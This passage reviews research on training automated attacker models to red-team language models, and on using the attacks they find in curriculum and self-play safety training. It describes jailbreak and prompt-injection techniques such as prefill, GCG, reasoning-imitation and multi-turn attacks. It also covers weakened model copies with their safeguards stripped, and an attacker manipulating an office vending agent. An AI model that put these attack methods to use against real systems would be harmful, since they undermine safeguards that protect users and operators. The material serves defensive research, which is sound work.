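The right source of targets depends mostly on what access the developer has. An outside tester who can only query the final target will usually have to rely on other released models, as Yin and colleagues did. This requires no access to anyone's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but the available models may differ so much in difficulty that the attacker can't progress from one to the next. Queries also get expensive, particularly near the top of the sequence. The pre-stage test takes 1,800 attempts per candidate on the GitHub cases, but this still costs much less than a full training run against a target that turns out to be too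 hard.

A company that has the target's weights can make weakened copies and control the size of each step. Fine-tuning the copies takes little compute, and most of the compute goes to running them during the attacker's training. Guo and colleagues use the copies one after another, so they need to run only one target model at a time. Auto-RT has to run both a copy and the real target. However, a prompt that fails on the copy scores 0 whatever the real target does, so a developer could skip querying the real target for those prompts. The company also has to keep the copies secure, because a capable model with its safeguards removed would be dangerous if it leaked.

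When the weights aren't available, placing examples of unsafe behavior in the target's context may temporarily weaken it. Liu and colleagues tried this on two models with around 70 billion parameters, which they treated as closed. Auto-RT's success rate was a little under 15% on both, compared with about 5% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weakening the target. The approach also works only if such examples influence the target, and they may not influence a well-defended model.

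A developer who already has a trained attacker should probably test it on the new target before trying any of these. If some of its attempts work, training can begin immediately, without intermediate targets.

### Attacks found, but no target trained

All this work makes attackers better at finding attacks, which is only the first half of a discovery effect. Yin and colleagues suggest using their attacker to train more robust targets but don't do so. The PISmith paper also leaves training the target alongside the attacker to future work, citing OpenAI's GPT-Red as an example of that approach. Guo and colleagues change their target only to make it less safe.

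Liu and colleagues come a little closer by attacking each model twice, the second time after applying defenses based on the strategies the first attack found. Averaged over the 16 models, the success rate was 38.4% in the first attack and 38.2% in the second. One model, R2D2, distorts the comparison because its rate rose from 12.5% to 41.8%. Without it, the average fell from 40.1% to 38.0%. Liu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that Auto-RT keeps finding new strategies. For a developer, it also means that defending against the strategies already found gave very little protection against a new search.

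Bullwinkel and colleagues do train the target, but they first keep it frozen while the attacker learns to write single prompts and then to attack over several turns of conversation. They then train the two models alternately. Like an easier target, the early stage gives the attacker some skill before the alternating training begins. But its difficulty comes from longer conversations with an unchanged model, so it can't show what a sequence of increasingly robust targets would add.

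Testing that for Terra would require a carefully chosen comparison. The attacker trained directly against Terra found no successful attacks, so a target trained on its successes would have nothing to learn from, and almost any staged method would look good by comparison. A more demanding test would use attacks that don't depend on a sequence of targets, such as ones written by people.

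## Ordering the target's safety training from easy to hard

Once a developer has collected attacks, from people or from a trained attacker, they can train the target on them in shuffled order or sorted from easy to hard. If the sorted version produces a more robust target, the difference is an ordering effect. Researchers tried easy-to-hard ordering on image classifiers several years before anyone applied it to the safety training of language models.

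### Raising attack strength for image classifiers

An attacker can make a classifier mistake a photograph of a frog for a truck by changing the pixels so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. A common way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which alters the image in small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error. More steps usually make a stronger attack. In *adversarial training*, the classifier trains on the altered images with their correct labels.

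Ordinary adversarial training uses a strong attack from the start. *Curriculum Adversarial Training* (Cai, Du and colleagues, 2018) starts with unaltered images and strengthens the attack one step at a time, up to 7 steps for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and 10 for SVHN (house numbers). Training moves to the next strength when accuracy has not improved for ten passes through the data, and resumes from the best version of the model so far.

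As training moved to stronger attacks, the classifier lost its accuracy against weaker ones. On SVHN, its accuracy against the six-step attack reached almost 100%, but fell below 10% once training moved to the nine-step attack. Cai and colleagues responded with *batch mixing*, in which every batch contains equal numbers of images from each attack strength used so far. The share of images that the classifier classified correctly under every attack of up to ten steps rose from 10.7% to 79.0%.

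That test covered only attacks as weak as those in training. The next table gives one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a wider range of attacks, including PGD with up to 100 steps. An image counts as correct only if no attack succeeds on it. "Rounding" means reducing each pixel value to one of 16 levels before classification.

| Training method | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
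| Ordinary adversarial training | 45.4% | 46.3% |
| Curriculum | 41.1% | 62.8% |
| Batch mixing, no curriculum | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.9% | 65.9% |

With both rounding and batch mixing, the curriculum raised accuracy from 39.9% to 65.9%, the paper's main result. Without rounding, the curriculum did slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training, and adding batch mixing left the classifier almost defenseless against attacks stronger than the last ones it had trained on. A developer who stages a language model's training should therefore test it on attacks beyond the final stage, since good results up to that stage may not hold against stronger attacks.

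### Matching the attack to the learner

In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because extra steps can overshoot the most damaging change. They instead measured how close each altered image came to the worst one the attack could reach. They also found that strong attacks early in training could make the classifier less robust. A classifier trained on a weak one-step attack for the first 20 of 120 passes ended up more robust than one trained on strong attacks throughout. Their full method starts with weak attacks and steadily raises the required strength until it reaches the maximum near the end of training.

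*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the schedule with a stopping rule. The attack stops altering an image as soon as the classifier gets it wrong, or up to three steps later. Fooling a weak classifier takes a step or two, and fooling a stronger one takes more, so the attacks get harder as the classifier improves.

The table compares these methods on CIFAR-10, using a larger network than before. C&W is a strong attack with a different objective from PGD's. Zhang and colleagues took the first three rows from Wang and colleagues and ran the same tests on their own method.

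| Training method | Ordinary images | 20-step PGD | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Cai and colleagues' curriculum | 77.4% | 46.1% | 42.3% |
| Wang and colleagues | 85.0% | 48.7% | 47.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, larger pixel changes in training | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |

In this retest, the original curriculum barely improved robustness against PGD and reduced it against C&W. Wang and colleagues gained about three points against PGD and half a point against C&W. With the usual limit on pixel changes, Zhang and colleagues gained almost no robustness, but their classifier was two points more accurate on ordinary images. They improved robustness by doubling the limit during training, which worked poorly with ordinary adversarial training.

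These gains are modest, and they don't come purely from order. All three methods create new attacks against the current classifier as it trains, so changing the schedule also changes the data.

### Direct preference optimization

For language models, Kumar and colleagues kept the data fixed. They trained their targets with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In the publisher's case, the prompt might be "Who killed the colonel?", the preferred answer y⁺ would keep the secret, and the rejected answer y⁻ would name the murderer. DPO makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, as measured against a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the target from before training. For one pair, the quantity to minimize is

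−log σ(z), where z = β[log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x))].

Here π is the target's probability of an answer, π_ref is the reference model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant β, which Kumar and colleagues set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss discourages the target from moving away from the reference model.

At the start, the target and the reference are identical, so z is 0. As the target learns, z rises and the pull of each pair, which is proportional to σ(−z), gets weaker. This factor is 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.018 at z = 4, where the pull is about a twenty-eighth of its original strength. Replacing the reference with a copy of the current target resets z to 0 and returns the pull to its original strength.

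### Three buckets and a moving reference

Kumar and colleagues call their method Staged-Competence. It begins by giving each pair a difficulty score, the *preference alignment margin*. They take the target before safety training, have it answer the prompt once, and use embeddings to compare the meaning of this answer with that of the two in the pair. The margin is

m = cos(own answer, safe answer) − cos(own answer, unsafe answer),

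where cos measures how similar two embeddings are. If the publisher's chatbot gives an answer with a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the pair counts as fairly easy. If the similarities are 0.4 and 0.9, the margin is −0.5 and the pair is hard.

A pair is hard in this sense when the target's natural answer resembles the pair's wrong answer. A blunt request that the target readily obeys can count as harder than a disguised one that it refuses, so sorting by margin could produce a very different order from sorting by attack strength. The score depends on a single randomly sampled answer, and safe and unsafe text about the same subject can look similar.

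The training then works like this:

1. Sort all the pairs by margin, from easy to hard, and divide them into three equal buckets.
2. Train the target on the easiest bucket with DPO. Start with the easiest pairs in the bucket and gradually let in the others.
3. Make the trained target the new reference model.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the medium bucket, then train on the hard one.

The moving reference comes from Curri-DPO, an earlier method for making models more helpful. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, Curri-DPO starts with four answers to each prompt, ranked from best to worst. The best and worst answers make an easy pair, the best and third-best a medium one, and the best two a hard one. These rankings only allow comparisons within a prompt, and an "easy" pair for one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair for another. Curri-DPO therefore shuffles the pairs within each difficulty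 bucket. The preference alignment margin puts every pair on the same scale, so pairs can also be ordered within a bucket.

### How fast a bucket opens

Within a bucket, a schedule from work on machine translation decides which pairs are eligible at each step. After t of T steps, the target can train on the easiest share

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²)t/T + c₀²)

of the bucket, where c₀ is the share available at the start. With c₀ = 0.1, the target begins with the easiest tenth. A quarter of the way through, the share is √(0.99 × 0.25 + 0.01) ≈ 0.51, so about half the bucket is eligible. Halfway through it is 71%, and the last pairs come in only at the end. Kumar and colleagues actually used c₀ = 0.01, which gives a smaller starting pool but almost the same shares later on.

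Because of the square root, new pairs become eligible quickly at first and more slowly later, when they are harder. If the algorithm picks evenly from the eligible pairs, those that enter first are picked more often. For a very small c₀, a pair at position d in the bucket, where 0 is the easiest and 1 the hardest, is picked about 2(1 − d) times as often as the average pair. Each stage has enough steps for five passes through its bucket, so the easiest pairs would appear about ten times each. Pairs in the hardest tenth would appear only about 0.5 times on average, and more than half of them might never appear.

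Staged-Competence therefore changes both the order of the pairs and how often the target trains on each one. It also drops each bucket when the next begins. The definition of a curriculum from Bengio and colleagues requires that no example's weight ever fall, so by that definition the whole sequence isn't strictly a curriculum.

### What the training achieved

The preference pairs came from two public datasets. In one, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because raters had only picked the safer of two bad answers. In the other, which mostly rewarded helpfulness, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe. Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. This left 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs, and they used about 7,400 of those for training.

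The targets were versions of Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 with 8 or 9 billion parameters, whose built-in safeguards other people had removed. Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times with different random seeds. On three benchmarks of harmful requests, the average share of harmful answers was 23.5% after ordinary DPO and 9.9% after Staged-Competence. The benchmark prompts differed so clearly from the training prompts that a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly.

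The second test used five jailbreak attacks. The prefill attack starts the target's answer with the opening words of a harmful one, and GCG adds odd-looking text that Kumar and colleagues optimized on the original model. The other three, including PAIR, adapt to each trained target. The attacks' average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%.

| Target | Ordinary DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
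| Llama 3 | 33.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3 | 48.0% | 31.2% |
| Yi-1.5 | 30.8% | 8.8% |

Every attack became less successful on every model, but the drop for PAIR on Llama 3 was smaller than the variation between training runs. The three adaptive attacks used only 40 harmful requests each, compared with about 400 for the others, so their results are less precise.

The targets refused 0.0% to 1.1% of the harmless XSTest prompts. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 0.9 to 3.0 points lower than with ordinary DPO.

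An earlier conference abstract by Kumar and colleagues reports larger reductions, of 16 percentage points in harmful responses and 20 percentage points in attack success. Both figures come from one training run per model, and the attack-success figure covers only the prefill attack and GCG, so the three-seed results are the ones to quote.

The judge was GPT-4o-mini. Two of the researchers checked it on 200 answers without knowing which model had written them, and it agreed with them on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful answers that the judge had marked as safe, so both targets are likely to be less safe than the main figures suggest. These errors could also plausibly make the improvement look slightly too big, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that the real improvement is, if anything, larger than the reported one, because ordinary DPO produces more harmful answers for the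 judge to miss. The judge was wrong about 13 of the 100 sampled answers it had marked as safe. If it was wrong about the same share in the main test, the true rates of harmful answers would be about 33% and 22%, and the gap would shrink from 13.6 points to about 12. This correction is probably too large, since roughly a third of the sample came from models with no safety training.

### How much of the gain comes from order

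Kumar and colleagues also tested simpler methods, of which Sequential is the most useful for measuring the effect of ordering. Sequential is ordinary DPO on the same pairs, sorted from easy to hard. It lowered the average share of harmful answers by about 4 points, compared with 13.6 points for Staged-Competence.

This is the best available estimate of the ordering effect, but it is rough. In the earlier version of the experiments, with one run per model, Sequential's reduction was about 8 points. Sequential also trains for five passes, presumably starting each with the easiest pairs, while Staged-Competence moves through the buckets only once. A single slow progression from easy to hard might have a larger effect than five quick ones.

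The earlier results show the combined effect of the parts. The next table gives the average reductions across the three models, in percentage points relative to ordinary DPO. Sqrt-Competence uses the gradual schedule on the whole dataset at once.

| Method | Moving reference | Order | Harmful answers | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | No | Easy to hard | 8.0 | 5.6 |
| Sqrt-Competence | No | Gradual schedule | 4.7 | 5.9 |
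| Curri-DPO | Yes | Three buckets, shuffled inside | 6.9 | 8.5 |
| Staged-Competence | Yes | Three buckets, gradual schedule inside | 16.1 | 19.9 |

The full method's gain was larger than the sum of the gains from Sqrt-Competence and Curri-DPO. Some of these figures would probably change with more seeds, as Sequential's did, but the moving reference and the gradual schedule seem to work better together than separately.

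The moving reference makes the larger gain hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues measured the gap between the target's log-probabilities for safe and unsafe answers during training. The gap jumped at each change of bucket and grew to about three times the gap under ordinary DPO. They take the jumps as a sign that the target learns something new from each level of difficulty. But a new reference resets z to 0, which would strengthen the updates even if the next bucket were no harder than the last. The target could have become safer just because it was free to move further from where it started.

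The paper's word-by-word analysis of the answers also fits this explanation. In ordinary DPO, much of the safety training may affect only the first few words, so an attack that gets past those can succeed. Staged-Competence made words throughout unsafe answers less likely, and the total reduction was again about three times as large as with ordinary DPO. This would help explain its resistance to the prefill attack, but a larger change in the same direction could produce that resistance regardless of the training order.

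Two more runs would help to separate these explanations. One would assign pairs to the three buckets at random and keep the moving reference, and the other would train from hard to easy. If random buckets worked nearly as well, the moving reference would account for most of the improvement. If training from hard to easy worked nearly as well, the improvement would not depend on increasing difficulty. Kumar and colleagues report neither run in the main experiments or the appendices.

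The training data were fixed, so the gains can't come from finding better attacks. The amount of training was also nearly equal, except in the earlier run on Yi, where Staged-Competence used four passes per stage instead of five because a fifth slightly reduced the quality of the model's answers. The comparison with ordinary DPO is therefore good evidence that the training schedule as a whole matters, though it remains uncertain how much of the gain comes from the order.

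### Less data, larger models and models that are already safe

In single runs on Llama 3 and Qwen3, Staged-Competence with 75% of the training data did better than ordinary DPO with all of it. With 50%, it still did better on Llama 3 but not on Qwen3. On Qwen3, 53.3% of its answers on the AdvBench benchmark were harmful, compared with 38.5% for ordinary DPO and 0.4% for Staged-Competence with all the data. Such a large swing suggests that a developer shouldn't rely on one small run.

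The method's effect depends on the data and the model. Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on 45,175 pairs from another public dataset. The average share of harmful answers was 35.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary DPO on Qwen3, but only 6.6 points lower on Llama 3, where it remained at 65.6%.

Its advantage over ordinary DPO was 1.5 points for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, 13 points at 4 billion and 29 points at 8 billion. Something other than size could explain this trend, because the 8-billion-parameter model came from a different source than the two smaller ones, and its safeguards may have been removed differently.

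The results for the original models, with their safeguards intact, are more relevant to most developers. Across the three models and three benchmarks, the average share of harmful answers was about 2.1% after ordinary DPO and 1.3% after Staged-Competence. The largest single change was from 6.7% to 3.8%. Ordinary DPO already brought most of the results close to zero, so these benchmarks left little room to improve. The five jailbreak attacks would have been a more demanding test, but Kumar and colleagues report them only for the models without safeguards. Training order might still help an already safe model resist attacks, but the paper provides no direct evidence of this.

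Scoring the pairs only once, before training, may also limit the method. A pair that was hard for the untrained target may be easy by the time training reaches its bucket. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compares fixed routes through a grid of difficulty levels with an adaptive version that chooses what comes next based on the model's progress. The adaptive version did best overall. The paper studied general alignment rather than safety, but its result fits the experience of Zhang and colleagues, who used an image classifier's mistakes to set the pace of its training.

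### Continue training or start again

In a live pipeline, the attacks arrive in stages, so the developer can't sort them all in advance. After each stage, the developer can either continue training the latest version of the target or retrain the original model on everything collected so far.

Continuing to train the same target takes less compute and means the attacker always faces an up-to-date target. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a framework of this kind, which keeps finding new jailbreaks and adapting the target to them. However, the target may forget how to handle earlier attacks. Restarting training on pooled data avoids favoring the latest attacks, but it takes more compute each time the collection grows.

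Suppose the publisher runs five stages, each producing 1,000 training pairs, and the chatbot makes one pass over its training data per stage. If it trains only on the new pairs each time, it processes 5,000 pairs. Retraining the original model on all the pairs collected so far after every stage processes 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000. A compromise, used in Active Attacks, is to train only on the new pairs during the search and retrain once at the end on the full collection, for a total of 10,000. This seems the best default when there is enough time for the final run.

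Pooled data can still be ordered by difficulty. The publisher can score the whole collection with the original model, sort it by score, and train on it in three buckets with a moving reference. If this works no better than shuffling, the publisher has wasted little compute, because scoring takes only one answer per prompt. The newly trained chatbot then needs its own round of attacks, since none of the earlier tests involved this version.

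Developers sometimes order the stages by type of attack instead of difficulty. In *A Hierarchical Two-Stage Adversarial Training Framework for Defending LLMs Against Jailbreak Attacks*, Reddy Shada (2025) trained targets first against attacks such as GCG, which change individual words or tokens, and then against attacks that rely on meaning and indirect phrasing. The attack success rate fell for every model tested. But the reported comparisons are only with undefended models and other defenses, so they can't show whether this order was better than the reverse, or than training on both types together.

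### How much old data to keep

A developer who continues from the latest version can mix old attacks into each new stage, a method often called *replay*. Cai and colleagues gave every attack strength an equal share of the batch. This protects old skills well but leaves less room for new ones with each stage. By the tenth stage of a red-teaming pipeline, an equal split would give the newest attacks only a tenth of the training data.

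Another choice is to reserve half of each batch for new attacks and divide the rest among the earlier stages. In the publisher's example, this would mean training on 1,000 pairs in the first stage and 2,000 in each of the next four, or 9,000 in all. That is slightly less training than using only the new pairs at each stage and then retraining at the end. The publisher could also take more pairs from any earlier stage whose attacks have started to work again. Nobody has established the right proportion for staged safety training, and it probably depends on how much the stages overlap.

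A target can forget what it learned from its original data as well as old attacks. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026) reports that training only on adversarial examples can damage performance on the original data, and that mixing in a moderate amount of original data brought substantial improvements. One of its mixtures uses one original example for every four adversarial ones. For a chatbot, the original data would include ordinary requests, such as a reader asking which novel to start with, paired with helpful answers.

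Staged-Competence has no replay between buckets, but its targets preferred the safe answer in 85 to 90% of held-out pairs, slightly more often than after ordinary DPO. This suggests they didn't forget the early buckets on a large scale. But all three buckets came from the same two datasets and were probably much more alike than questions about the plot and attempts to get a customer's address. A live pipeline that moves between such different risks may need replay.

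### Finding out what the target has forgotten

The simplest way to detect forgetting is to rerun the attacks from every earlier stage after each update. The publisher might get the following results, which are invented.

| Version of the chatbot | Direct questions | Coursework | Film students |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 3% | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 4% | 6% | – |
| After stage 3 | 15% | 7% | 5% |

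If the publisher tested only the newest kind of attack, the third version would look fine, with 5% of attacks succeeding. But the first column shows that direct questions, which the model had mostly learned to handle, are working as attacks again.

Stored prompts make versions easy to compare, but they can make a target look too safe. The publisher should therefore also keep a copy of the attacker from each stage to write new prompts. For each test, 200 attempts will usually reveal a rise in the success rate from 2% to 8%, or about 16 successes instead of 4. With 50 attempts, the expected rise is from 1 success to 4, which could easily be due to chance. Five stages require 15 of these tests, or 3,000 attempts at 200 each.

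Separate success rates can understate how exposed the target is overall. If five kinds of attack each work on a different 5% of requests, a quarter of all requests are vulnerable to at least one of them. Cai and colleagues avoided this problem by counting an image as correct only if the classifier withstood every attack up to the current strength. They used this combined score to decide when to increase the strength and which version of the classifier to keep.

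The publisher could adopt the same rule and move to the next stage only when the combined score has stopped improving. If the score falls after an update, the publisher can restore the previous version and repeat the stage with more replay. If the old attacks still start working again, it should retrain from the original model on the pooled data.

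## Raising difficulty through self-play between attacker and target

In *self-play*, the attacker and the target train against each other, so each faces a harder opponent whenever the other improves. The developer doesn't have to choose what goes into each stage or decide when it ends, as in staged training. Strictly, the term means one model plays both sides, but researchers also use it for separate models that learn together.

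### How the pair can go round in circles

Self-play doesn't guarantee progress, because each model learns to beat its current opponent and may lose skills it no longer needs. Suppose the publisher's attacker knows two strategies, asking for help with coursework and asking for fiction. The chatbot can specialize in resisting one or learn a broad defense that is slightly weaker against each than a specialized one. The success rates below are invented.

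| Attack | Specialized against coursework | Specialized against fiction | Broad defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coursework | 10% | 60% | 15% |
| Fiction | 60% | 10% | 15% |

While the attacker uses coursework, the chatbot does best by specializing against it, which lowers the attacker's success rate from 15% to 10%. The attacker then switches to fiction and succeeds 60% of the time. The chatbot specializes against fiction and loses its defense against coursework, so the attacker switches back. The success rate can swing between 60% and 10% indefinitely without either model improving.

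A pool of past opponents removes the advantage of specializing. If the chatbot trains equally against saved copies of both attackers, either specialized defense fails 35% of the time on average, while the broad one fails only 15%. A pool of past chatbots helps the attacker too. Suppose the attacker finds a third strategy that works 40% of the time against either specialized chatbot. Against the latest chatbot alone, the abandoned strategy works better, at 60%. Against both chatbots, the old strategies average 35%, so the new one is worth developing.

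The pool can also hold past attacks instead of past attackers. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, store successful attacks and count how often each one works (s) and fails (f) when they replay it. They estimate its threat as

(1 + s)/(2 + s + f).

A new attack with one success scores 2/3, and a single refusal lowers this only to 1/2, so one lucky refusal doesn't remove it from the pool. The counts shrink by a tenth each round, which gives old evidence less weight. But with the default settings, two refusals in a row can delete a new attack, and if the target later becomes vulnerable to it again, testing against the pool won't show this.

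Their definition of forgetting has a similar gap. It counts forgetting only if the average success rate of attacks that worked at one point in training has risen since. In the publisher's cycle, the success rate for coursework falls from 60% to 10% and then returns to 60%, so the net change is zero and the definition misses the forgetting. Comparing the current rate with the lowest one since the attack first worked would detect it.

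### SEAS: two models trained in batches

Early co-training alternated between large batches of attacks and updates. *SEAS* (Diao, Li et al., 2024) built both the attacker and the target from Llama-3-8B. It first trained the attacker on 16,000 prompts covering various harms and attack styles, and gave the target no special safety training. In each of three rounds, the attacker wrote 25,000 prompts, the target answered each one five times, and Llama Guard 2 marked the unsafe answers. DPO then trained the attacker to prefer prompts that had drawn unsafe answers, and the target to prefer its safe answer to a prompt over its unsafe one. Unlike MART, SEAS therefore trained the target directly on successful attacks.

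Diao and colleagues then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the target, which is a good way to look for cycling.

| Attacker | Original target | Target after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

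Each new attacker was stronger against every target, and each new target resisted the earlier attackers better, so there is no sign of cycling over three rounds. But the final attacker still beat the final target 74.0% of the time. Only 7.0% of attacks in the team's fixed test set succeeded against the same target, so that test alone would have made the target look much safer.

When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B, the final attacker succeeded only 1.1% of the time against the final target. They present the two runs as consistent, and the target did improve in both. But the difference matters if self-play is meant to set the difficulty, because the attacker ended the first run well ahead of the target and ended the second with almost nothing left to learn from.

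They also trained the original Llama target once on the data from all three rounds. On the fixed test set, 26.8% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 7.0% for the target updated three times. The order of the data could explain this gap, but so could the DPO reference model, which was replaced at the start of each of the three updates, as in Staged-Competence. The target trained once also did much worse on two tests of general chat ability, so that run may just have gone badly.

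### A learning opponent against a fixed one

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2025) compares self-play with training against a fixed opponent. In its method, Self-RedTeam, one model plays both attacker and target and learns continuously instead of in large batches. The attacker rewrites harmful and harmless requests. The target loses points for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one, so refusing everything is a poor strategy.

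In theory, the method guarantees that the target gives no unsafe answers if the players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that a reward model scores unsafe answers below zero and plain refusals at zero. The target can always refuse, so its average score must be at least zero. If any prompt led to a negative score, the attacker could do better by sending that prompt every time, which contradicts the equilibrium. Every answer must therefore score at least zero.

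The argument is sound, but real training may never reach an equilibrium, as the publisher's cycle shows. The guarantee also depends on what the reward model scores as safe, and a target that refused everything would satisfy the guarantee too.

The results table compares two versions of Qwen2.5-14B, one trained through self-play and the other through reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. Both versions also trained on ordinary helpful answers.

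| Test | Before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, attacks that worked | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial attacks that worked | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| DAN, attacks that worked | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6% | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Self-play did better on the first two tests and made no difference on DAN, a set of role-play jailbreaks. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of an opponent that keeps learning, because the fixed prompts didn't come from a trained attacker and the self-play run processed about 50% more samples. Saving the self-play attacks and training a fresh target on them would isolate that benefit better.

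The attacker also used more varied tactics against a changing opponent. Against a fixed target, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, while in self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%. This variety depended partly on letting the model reason privately before each move, since self-play without that reasoning produced the least varied attacks of all.

### GPT-Red: self-play at OpenAI

GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026, is by far the largest published example. It mainly looks for prompt injections. OpenAI built most of GPT-Red's training environments by adapting tasks it already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email, calling software functions and editing code, and some environments involve images. If the publisher had an agent that answered readers' letters, an attacker in this setup could control the text of one letter but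 not the agent's instructions.

Each episode works like this:

1. The pipeline picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the agent to leak private data.
2. The attacker sees part of the defender's work and the place where its text will go.
3. It tries out attacks on the defender, revises them and submits one.
4. Automatic checks give the attacker zero if it has broken the rules.
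5. The defender meets the submitted attack in the middle of its task and carries on.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the original task. Both then learn from the result.

The defender has to finish its task, so it can't succeed by stopping whenever it sees something suspicious. Other environments test whether a chatbot follows rules that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. The checks reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask for a translation, because the answer wouldn't tell the attacker anything new.

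Step 3 lets the attacker search while it works. Wallace and colleagues tested this with an untrained attacker, comparing a series of revised attacks with the same number of independent attempts. Revision succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker sometimes also receives the probability the defender gave each word, which many outside attackers wouldn't have.

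In smaller experiments on rule-following, the attacker's success rate dipped as the defender learned to resist one strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. The publisher's cycle would produce the same pattern, so the dips alone don't show progress. Tests between saved versions of the attacker and defender are more convincing, because later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender.

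Defenders also became robust faster, and to a greater degree, when they trained against a learning attacker than against a frozen one. But the frozen attackers had no attack training, so the benefit could come from facing a well-trained attacker rather than one that keeps learning.

Self-play with a single defender often left the attacker with a narrow set of strategies, so Wallace and colleagues used a population of defenders with different strengths. In an early test with nine frozen models, attacks developed for one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues describe the defenders for GPT-Red both as learning at the same time and as a suite of past models, so it isn't clear how many kept changing during the final run. That run started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much compute as the reinforcement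 learning for a recent GPT-5 production model.

### What GPT-Red found and what it did for GPT-5.6

Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in more scenarios than human red-teamers had, though the researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. They also gave GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 ten data-theft tasks that GPT-Red hadn't trained on. The two did about equally well on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the hard ones. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red also tricked the agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office into cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

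OpenAI had used attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red since GPT-5.2, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. It held out the stronger half of these attacks for testing, along with some complete datasets and every agentic coding task. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks on these held-out tests. When GPT-Red made new attacks on GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts worked on average. After a person corrected one grading error, the results showed that none of the competition's human-written attacks had worked.

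The largest gain was against attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. These attacks came from another attacker that OpenAI had trained, so they are weaker evidence of resistance to unfamiliar methods than the held-out coding tasks. It is also unknown how much of the improvement GPT-Red caused, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training and there is no comparison with a GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks.

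OpenAI ran all of these tests itself, on its own models and partly on internal data. Wallace and colleagues say they also set out to measure over-refusal but give no figures for it. In the nearest outside evidence, the attacker that Yin and colleagues trained on a sequence of targets often beat both GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra when it had ten attempts per case. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks were different and OpenAI doesn't specify which version of GPT-5.6 it tested. But they show that a success rate of a few percent or less for one attacker can be a poor guide to how often another will succeed.

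Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks over several turns, and content-policy jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to produce forbidden material). The prompt injection results are therefore not evidence that GPT-5.6 is equally robust to these other kinds of attack.

### Microsoft's plan followed by self-play

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, published in June 2026 by Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft, trains an attacker in planned stages before starting self-play. The attacker first learns to write single prompts against a frozen GPT-4.1. It can then train on conversations of up to three turns, adjusting each message to the last reply. In the final stage, the attacker and target take turns training, switching every ten steps. Half of the target's training requests are harmful and half are harmless, and it earns rewards for answering the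 harmful ones safely and the harmless ones helpfully.

Longer conversations made the attacks more effective. With a 14-billion-parameter attacker, the success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench was 79.1% for single prompts and 90.0% for conversations. However, all the targets in the main results trained with single-prompt attackers. The middle stage therefore produced a stronger attacker but did not contribute to the reported safety gains.

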